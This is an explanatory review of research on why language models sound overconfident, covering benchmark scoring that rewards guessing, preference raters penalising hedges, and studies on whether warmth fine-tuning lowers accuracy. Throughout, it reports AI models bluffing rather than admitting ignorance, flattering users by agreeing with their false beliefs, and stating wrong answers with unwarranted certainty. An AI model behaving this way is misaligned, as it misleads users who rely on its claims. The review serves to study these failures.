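All of the five judge models except GPT-4 Turbo rank plain replies first, boosted ones second and hedged ones last. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in their reward model. Larger judges were generally less affected by wording, though GPT-4o still rejected many correct replies because of it. All five models are now old.

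Adding hedges was enough to reverse the ranking of two GPT models. With Llama 3 70B as judge and no reference answer, the stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons before the researchers added hedges to its replies and 22.8% afterward.

Wording made little difference to people doing the reference-answer task. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain and boosted replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample was only 100 replies, and judging correctness is a different task from choosing a preferred reply. Still, together with the results of Hosking and colleagues, this result suggests that raters rely on tone when they can't easily check the facts, as is often the case for preference raters.

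### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers also train and compare models on questions with known answers, which can be scored without relying on raters' taste. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of scoring these questions encourages bluffing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below an answer that looks fair but contains invented facts.

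Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. Even at 1% a guess is worth more than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold *t*, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, and putting the rule in the question so that the model can act on it. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

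$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2.) The guess at 30% now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should decline. In a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend rewriting existing benchmarks this way, since specialised tests of hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

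Changing how answers are scored can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, with 24% right against 22%. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

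Training experiments also support the argument. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3 8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely declined to answer before training, but afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia set. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though it got slightly fewer right overall. A model could maximise this reward by declining every question, but this one still answered 44.8% of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

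This argument explains why models answer questions they should decline, but not why they answer without hedging. A marker who checks only the facts gives "I think it's Lilongwe" and "It's Lilongwe" the same score. Right-or-wrong marking discourages hedging only if the marker is an AI judge that rejects hedged answers for their wording, as GPT-4o often did. The push towards unhedged answers seems to come mainly from the preferences of raters or of the models that stand in for them.

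### Does this training make models indifferent to truth?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) goes further and argues that truth has no influence on what a model learns from these incentives. Preference training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and in DeVilling's view none of these encodes truth. The argument builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who care only about the impression their words make. DeVilling extends the definition to systems without intentions, so that a system produces bullshit if its rewards depend on the audience's impression and not on the evidence. The argument is conceptual and uses illustrations such as an assistant that promises a parcel in three to five days without access to any shipping records.

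Correctness still somewhat influences both human ratings and model answers. Factual errors lowered the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, though by less than they should have. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Models' use of hedges and boosters also tracks correctness to some extent. Across the nine models that Zhou and colleagues prompted, boosted answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, where random guessing would score 25%.

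When Leng and colleagues compared copies of the same reply that differed in expressed confidence, the more confident copy scored higher regardless of whether the reply was good or bad. Well-calibrated probabilities do not help users if the model still states every answer as plain fact, so DeVilling proposes having raters explicitly judge whether a reply identifies gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Are raters wrong to mark hedges down?

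Raters may have good reasons for disliking hedges, since hedged replies are often less useful. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound uncertain, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% of replies, and some of the other replies were little more useful than a refusal. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Hedged answers are also more likely to be wrong, as the 32% and 53% above show, so a rater who can't check the facts would pick more correct answers by avoiding hedged ones.

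A model that puts "possibly" in every sentence doesn't help its reader tell good claims from bad, and training could produce such a model if it didn't penalise hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. Each caption can contain a certain number of hedges without penalty, and longer captions are allowed more. Every hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value.

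These points justify a small penalty for hedging a right answer, and the ideal order set out by Fein and colleagues allows one. What matters is whether hedging a wrong answer brings any benefit. Suppose a hedge costs *c* points when the answer is right and gains *g* points when it is wrong. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then gains on average by hedging when

$$(1-p)\,g>p\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{g}{g+c}$$

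If hedging raises the score of a wrong answer by as much as it lowers the score of a right one, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 50% sure. If the gain, *g*, is three times the loss, it should hedge below 75%. In the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, *g* was negative because hedging lowered the scores of wrong answers too, so hedging loses points however unsure the model is.

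A rater who compares two replies to one question can't tell an empty hedge from an informative one, because the difference shows only over many answers. In Zhou and colleagues' game, when hedges marked only wrong answers, participants needed about 20 rounds to learn to rely on almost every boosted answer and almost no hedged one. Raters who provide preference data rarely get that experience. The safeguard in *ClaimDiff-RL* can't distinguish the two kinds of hedge either, because it counts words such as "perhaps" and "might" without checking whether the model had any reason for doubt.

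## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

Two research groups have tried to isolate the effect of a model's tone, and they disagree about whether warmth makes it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that warmth training raised error rates in all five models they tested. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reply that training on the same kind of conversations does as much damage even when the tone is left unchanged.

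### Five models and 1,617 conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They spread the sample evenly over factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and other requests, so that the models would not learn to associate warmth with one kind of task. They then had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in these conversations as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking, and instructed it not to change the facts. To check the rewrites, they compared 50 of them with the originals.

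The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. They measured warmth with SocioT and confirmed it with human raters. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after the second pass.

The test questions came from four sets with checkable answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as if the patient were the user's relative. The fourth set, from the MASK benchmark, covers conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

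After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between models and tasks. The original models got only 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task, so the relative increase averaged about 60%. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

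The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When the remark expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the remark expressed admiration for the model, and remarks expressing anger, happiness or closeness did not change it significantly.

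When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Only part of this is extra sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when users stated no belief. In the regression behind the 11-point figure, the gap without a false belief was about 7.6 points, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

### From 7 points to "10 to 30"

The *Nature* abstract says that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which is hard to square with an average of 7.43. The explanation lies in the detailed results, which the researchers published in a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). These are the rises in errors, averaged over the four tasks, in percentage points:

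| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Including the other personal remarks, the error rate rises by 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and context, nearly all of them involving Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. The largest rise is 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user states a false belief. The headline range therefore describes the larger increases, not what a typical user would see. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) also lead their press release with the extreme, calling warm chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

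According to the paper, all five models became less accurate after warmth training, but the losses varied too much to summarize with one number. Llama 8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but a great deal when users were sad. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, lost less accuracy when users were sad than it did on plain questions.

### Could something other than warmth be responsible?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested for general harm. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the warm models had evidently kept their knowledge. Models answer MMLU with a letter and GSM8K with a number, so warmth may reduce accuracy mainly when a model answers in conversation.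 Llama 8B fits this idea, since it was the only model with a clear loss on MMLU but had the smallest rise in errors on plain questions.

Answer length explains little of the rise in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies were wrong more often, probably partly because GPT-4o accepted a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer. Adjusting for length lowered the average rise from 7.43 points to 6.99.

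In the most important check, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. On plain questions, cold training lowered Llama 70B's error rate by 7.1 points, while warm training had raised it by 4.8. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

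The cold control has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o's cold training was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) than in its warm training, which could by itself have reduced the harm to accuracy. The two open models used the same settings for warm and cold training. Second, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, cold and warm text may differ in more than warmth. Assistants already write fairly neutral prose, so training on cold replies may have required a smaller change.

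Finally, the researchers told three models to be warm through a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) instead of training them to be warm. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. Qwen 32B's error rate rose by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when users stated a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues also report drops of up to 12 points for Llama 70B in *Nature*, but in the averages in their preprint, the warm prompt made Llama 70B more accurate in 15 of 18 conditions.

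### Proposed causes

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two hypotheses. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so training text may contain many examples of warmth conflicting with honesty. Alternatively, raters in preference training may reward warmth over correctness. In either case, fine-tuning for warmth would strengthen a link between warmth and inaccuracy that the model had already learned.

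Both ideas fit the results for false beliefs, where the user has stated a belief that a warm speaker might avoid contradicting. They fit MedQA less well, because errors rose most on that set even though a plain medical question gives the model no opinion to agree with. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the model attending to comfort instead of the problem, or from a cause unrelated to kindness.

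The researchers consider their method conservative in some respects, because they trained on varied rather than intimate conversations and tested questions with clear answers. However, commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. Training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, might avoid the loss of accuracy, but they did not test this.

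### The case for distribution shift

Shi and colleagues object that the *Nature* study did not include a model trained on the original replies. Fine-tuning makes a model's output more like its training examples, and if these differ from the test material (a mismatch called distribution shift), the model can lose skills it had before. ShareGPT consists largely of long, meandering conversations, while the tests consist of single factual questions, so training on ShareGPT could reduce accuracy whatever the tone of the replies.

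One of the warm replies that Ibrahim and colleagues print suggests how training for warmth could cause errors. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, warm Mistral Small began "I'm sorry for the mix-up earlier. You're absolutely right", although there had been no earlier message. It then named John Swinney, who was the next leader. The apology seems to be carried over from longer conversations in which users correct the assistant. Mistral also had by far the largest rise in errors on plain questions.

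To test their explanation, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations in three versions. One kept the original replies, and another rewrote them to be warm. The third, called adaptive, matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, maths and code, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medical and other high-stakes matters, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, and a Qwen3 model previously trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

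They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples resembling the tests, mostly from the training portions of the same benchmarks or closely related ones. GPT-4o wrote the answers, either all warm or in the adaptive tones. This set had no version with unaltered replies.

The table shows how much scores changed from those of the untrained models, in percentage points averaged over the three models. The MASK row measures honesty, and the other rows measure accuracy.

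| Test | ShareGPT, unaltered | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Task-matched, warm | Task-matched, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| GSM8K | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| MASK | −3.3 | +5.0 | +20.3 | −15.0 | +2.0 |

Training on unaltered ShareGPT replies lowered accuracy on the three factual tests by 6.3 points on average, and training on warm ones lowered it by 5.9, so warmth did not add to the loss here. Both drops are close to the 7.43 points in the *Nature* study. With task-matched data, warm training lowered accuracy on the same tests by only 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the data caused most of the damage, but accept that tone still matters for some tasks.

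The task-matched result is weaker evidence than it looks. That set was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set, and both runs made one pass at the same learning rate, so the task-matched models had far less training in which to drift. Practice on the benchmarks' own training questions could also have offset some of the harm. On a counselling test, the task-matched warm versions scored only slightly higher for empathy than the base models with Llama and DeepSeek (by 0.14 and 0.09 on a five-point scale), and lower with Qwen, though other empathy measures ranked them above the base and adaptive versions in nearly every comparison.

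### Adaptive tone, warm prompts and rewards for empathy

Adaptive training did best at what it was designed for. With task-matched data, it raised the share of questions on which Llama resisted agreeing with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, though Llama still agreed more than 90% of the time. It also raised Qwen's honesty on MASK by 20 points. But it lowered Llama's score on a programming test by 11 points and did worse than uniform warmth on MedQA in all three models.

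Prompts had very different effects in different models. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts, including the one from the *Nature* study, on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 8B. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell step by step from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts grew warmer. Its accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 73.2% to 62.0% under the *Nature* prompt, though exact-match scoring could have penalised correct answers that were chatty. A prompt asking for warmth only on emotional topics avoided nearly all of this loss.

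With Llama, the *Nature* prompt raised GSM8K from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions led the model to show its working. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the low starting score reflects the answer format more than Llama's ability at maths. But the same prompt lowered TruthfulQA from 74.3% to 57.9%, MedQA from 55.0% to 42.6%, and a test of medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7%. Training data can't explain these losses, because Llama received only a prompt and no further training.

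In a smaller experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen 2.5 7B for empathy, as judged by another model. Its score on the counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points and most other scores barely moved. This was one run on one model, with no comparison run that rewarded something other than empathy.

Shi and colleagues also added emotional remarks to 1,664 questions. Unlike in the *Nature* study, warm training did not consistently make models more vulnerable to these remarks. The remarks cut the medical reasoning accuracy of Llama without warm training from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering. The task-matched warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%.

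### Why the two controls disagree

Cold rewrites did little harm in one study, and unaltered replies did a lot in the other. If ShareGPT conversations were damaging in themselves, cold training should have suffered too. The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, ShareGPT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
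| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.00002 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8 billion parameters |
| Control | Cold rewrites, on the three largest models | Unaltered replies, on all three models |
| Answers to factual tests | Free text, marked by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not run the cold control on it. Their MMLU result suggests small models are easier to damage. The ShareGPT runs also used about five times as much training material, counting repeats, with adjustments twice as large. Heavy training might therefore harm small models whatever the tone of the replies, while light training might harm larger models only when the replies are warm.

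The replies also came from different models. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold versions for the *Nature* study. According to the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, it made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. The unaltered replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier. Training a newer model to imitate an older one could lower its accuracy, and a rewrite by GPT-4o might undo part of that harm. This would explain why DeepSeek lost 14 points on TriviaQA after training on unaltered replies but only 5 after training on warm ones.

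The difference in test formats may matter most. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training reduced accuracy in free-text answers but had almost no effect on multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which gives a warm model little chance to reassure anyone. Shi and colleagues' base scores also mostly match the scores they report under a prompt that forbids "emotional language, pleasantries, or supportive commentary". If the trained models received the same prompt, it may have suppressed the behaviour under dispute.

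Results on the MASK honesty test complicate the case for distribution shift. In this test, researchers first find out what a model treats as true and then put it under pressure, for instance by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Ibrahim and colleagues instead used the set as plain questions with right and wrong answers. After warm training on data matched to the test tasks, honesty fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek, even though factual accuracy held steady. The adaptive versions, trained on the same questions, scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher on honesty than the warm ones, respectively.

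Three things weaken this evidence that warmth makes models less honest. First, the adaptive data included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which teach a model to disagree as well as to sound different. Second, in the ShareGPT runs, all three models were more honest after warm training than after training on unaltered replies, by 8, 2 and 15 points. Third, the MASK test used here has only 125 questions, so its scores are noisy. When Shi and colleagues tested Llama and DeepSeek again on 100 MASK questions, the untrained Llama scored 36%, down from 50%. The warm versions were again less honest than the untrained ones, this time by 7 and 10 points.

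Each group has probably found a real effect. Fine-tuning on old chat logs can lower a small model's accuracy by several points whatever the tone, so some of the *Nature* result for Llama 8B and perhaps Mistral Small may have little to do with warmth. But this general distribution shift can't explain the gap between the warm and cold versions of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, which were fine-tuned with the same conversations and settings, or why a warm prompt harmed models that had not been fine-tuned. It is still unclear how much of that gap is due to warmth and how much to warm replies being further from a model's usual style.

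A decisive experiment would need to include models trained on neutral paraphrases, which neither group trained. The model that writes the warm replies would also rewrite every original without changing its tone. Researchers would then train copies of the same models, small and large, on original, neutral, cold and warm replies of similar length, with the same settings and several runs of each. They would ask every copy the same questions in free text and as multiple choice. If distribution shift causes the errors, the neutral copies should make as many as the warm ones. If warmth causes them, the warm copies should make more than the neutral ones, especially in free text. To separate the effect of warmth from that of unfamiliar text, the researchers could add another unfamiliar style, such as legal prose, and measure how probable each set of replies was under the model before training. A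 simpler first step would be to give the free-text questions from the *Nature* study to the models that Shi and colleagues have already trained.

### From lost accuracy to overconfidence

Both groups measured whether answers were right or honest, not how sure they sounded. A loss of accuracy harms calibration only if expressed confidence fails to fall with it. For a set of answers,

$$\text{overconfidence}=\text{average expressed confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

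Suppose a model answers 100 questions in wording that conveys 85% confidence and gets 80 right. It is overconfident by 5 points. If warmth training reduces the number of right answers to 73 and the wording still conveys 85% confidence, overconfidence rises by 7 points, to 12. With sad users, it would rise by about 12 points instead of 7.

This is an inference, not a finding of either study, and it depends on the assumption about wording. If warm models hedged more as they became less accurate, their calibration might not change. It also depends on the starting point. If a model conveyed 75% confidence and its score fell from 80 of 100 answers right to 73, it would go from 5 points underconfident to 2 points overconfident, and its calibration would improve slightly.

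The warm replies printed in Ibrahim and colleagues' paper don't settle whether models word their answers as confidently after warmth training. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, GPT-4o named the Second World War without hedging and added that the United States had played a significant role in it. But Qwen 32B, when given a psychiatric case, said that the symptoms "could point to" bipolar disorder and that only a professional could decide.

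The scoring ignores such differences in wording. It also leaves out most refusals, including replies in which a model says it doesn't know. On medical questions, Llama 70B declined 4.5% of the time before warmth training and 0.4% afterwards, and Llama 8B changed similarly. Mistral Small declined more often on all four sets after training. These counts are rough because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", which would also catch "I can't imagine how hard this is".

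No published study seems to have measured calibration before and after training a model for warmth. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for words that express certainty. As a control, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. On 1,000 MMLU questions, calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model rewarded for sycophancy. These differences were well within chance, so they are not evidence of the collapse described in the title.

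That result is weak evidence about warmth. Sahoo notes that the model resisted the pressure, correcting the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training began, so the training may have been too short to change it much. The calibration scores also measure internal confidence on questions where no user had stated an opinion. A model could keep that confidence well calibrated and still sound too sure when reassuring a sad user. To test that, researchers would have to rate how decisive the original and warm models' free-text replies sound and compare those ratings with how often the replies are right.

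## Can a model express doubt in everyday words as people do?

People use probability words loosely, so a model that hedges has no exact standard to meet. In an online quiz run by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, more than 5,000 people gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases. Kucharski (2026), in *CAPphrase*, published the answers, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how widely they spread:

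| Phrase | Median reading | Middle 80% of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

Participants largely agreed on what phrases at the extremes and exact middle of the probability scale meant, but disagreed about much of the rest. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts officially use it for a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, but the typical participant read it as 60%. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

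These ranges suggest that a speaker has about four levels of confidence that most listeners will distinguish: "almost certain", "likely", "might happen" and "almost no chance". Even four may be too many, since the participants were mostly highly educated native speakers from Britain and America. They also saw the phrases without context, but Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, placed 29 phrases in ordinary situations and still found large differences in interpretation among 881 Dutch speakers, including among the statisticians.

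Context also shifts the meaning of a phrase. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the same words as a higher probability when they described a common event. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They apparently assumed the speaker was softening bad news.

### Words or percentages?

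Thimons recommends attaching percentages to probability words wherever precision matters, but numbers in conversation are less exact than they look. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners expect this rounding, so they hear "50%" as approximate and "52%" as precise. A model that says it is 63% sure may therefore imply a measurement that nobody has made, whereas "probably" makes clear that the estimate is rough. Needless precision can also sound pedantic, and people with weak numeracy may misread it.

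Studies have tended to find that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers, so an assistant that imitates speakers may not express probabilities the way its listeners prefer. The preference also depends on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues write that speakers favour numbers in medicine, where misunderstandings can have serious consequences, although according to the title of a study they cite for this, most family physicians describe the risks of side effects in words. The phrasing around a number also matters. People find "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy, and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging.

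### The case for imitating people

Ulmer and colleagues argue that people will understand a model's doubts intuitively only if it imitates some human habits of speech, an approach they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". If they are right, natural-sounding language is part of the remedy for overconfidence. They argue that users will treat anything that converses as somewhat human and expect it to hedge as a person would, but they don't want developers to make models seem more human in general. In a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, ChatGPT misidentified 67% of the news articles it was asked about, but hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

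Under the proposal, a model should use the same phrase for the same level of confidence in every conversation, as individual people mostly do. It should also consider what the user already knows and how much risk the user will accept, and explain why it is unsure. Few researchers have worked on anything like this. Of the methods in 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, 61% had models state their confidence as a number, and only 19% had them put hedges in the answer itself.

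The researchers also tested how consistently current models hedge. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. The way the models expressed doubt changed with the role. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The calibration of their stated percentages also varied widely between roles, with errors of up to 44%.

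For words, the researchers used Yule's *Y*, which measures whether hedges go with wrong answers and boosters with right ones. Let *h* and *b* be the numbers of hedged and boosted answers, with subscripts for right and wrong:

$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{h_w\,b_r}-\sqrt{h_r\,b_w}}{\sqrt{h_w\,b_r}+\sqrt{h_r\,b_w}}$$

Suppose a model hedges 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and boosts 10 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Its score is (40 − 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.6. A model that hedges every wrong answer and boosts every right one scores 1, and a model whose wording is unrelated to correctness scores 0. Ulmer and colleagues report scores ranging from perfect use to the reverse, where models hedge right answers and boost wrong ones. However, the formula printed in their paper multiplies the counts in different pairs and would give 0 in this example. If they used the printed formula, their scores measure how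 often models hedged, not how appropriately they did so.

They trace part of the inconsistency to training text. The number 100 is unusually common in newspapers, where people often say they are "100 per cent" certain, while 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments. In three of the four collections of example conversations they checked, boosters outnumbered hedges. Phrases that were more frequent in their text samples also tended to be more frequent in the models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53, though they could not confirm the models had trained on those texts.

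Ulmer and colleagues accept that imitating human speech won't remove some differences between a model and a human speaker. People guard against bad information by judging whether a speaker is reliable and a claim is plausible. But users can't see how a model reached its answer, and they often know too little about the subject they're asking about to spot a mistake. A model can also mislead them without intending to deceive, so there is no motive for them to detect.

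The monarch experiment also shows a difficulty with the proposal. People hedge more with their superiors, and the models already imitated this well, but they didn't consistently use the same phrase for the same level of confidence. Developers would have to copy people's consistency without their deference, even though both are natural.

### Do hedges follow internal confidence?

In 2024, Yona and colleagues ran the first systematic test, with discouraging results. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. They scored each answer for faithful expression, on a scale where a model that never hedges gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57, even though repeated sampling showed considerable uncertainty about some answers.

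An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Adding worked examples to the instruction brought the same model's score back down to 0.53. The prompts did produce hedges, but the models often hedged answers they would have repeated if asked again and failed to hedge answers they would have changed.

Yona and colleagues interpreted hedges as a person would. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan gave models an easier test, which was whether they use each hedge consistently, even if people would use it differently. For example, if a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 90%, readers would misunderstand it, but anyone who knew the pattern could still infer the model's confidence. To look for such patterns, Liu and Cohan averaged a model's internal confidence across all the sentences in which it used a given phrase. They did this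 for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

Within a single dataset, the codes were fairly stable. A phrase's average predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to 0.12 to 0.29. The same phrase generally went with lower internal confidence on harder datasets, so a user would have to know how hard a question was for the model to interpret its "probably".

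The phrases also differed little in the internal confidence they stood for. Liu and Cohan measured this spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and found values from 0.08 to 0.29, with the two Gemini 3 models lowest. If a model's phrases average 0.9, a coefficient of 0.08 means a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" would stand for nearly the same confidence. The small prediction errors are therefore less impressive, because a model whose phrases all mean roughly the same thing is easy to predict.

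For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between phrase rankings on different datasets was 0.68 or higher, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B.

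Larger models used phrases more consistently across datasets but distinguished less between one phrase and another. Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty narrowed the differences further. In Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13. All these results come from short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, and longer replies can convey doubt in other ways.

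### Scoring how sure a text sounds

Counting hedges misses much of what makes longer prose sound sure, since a paragraph can be forceful without containing "definitely". Researchers have therefore tried to measure assertiveness directly. For *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues collected 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing and model output, and had 14 people rate each one's assertiveness. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings. Its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods, which used word lists or training on scientific and news articles.

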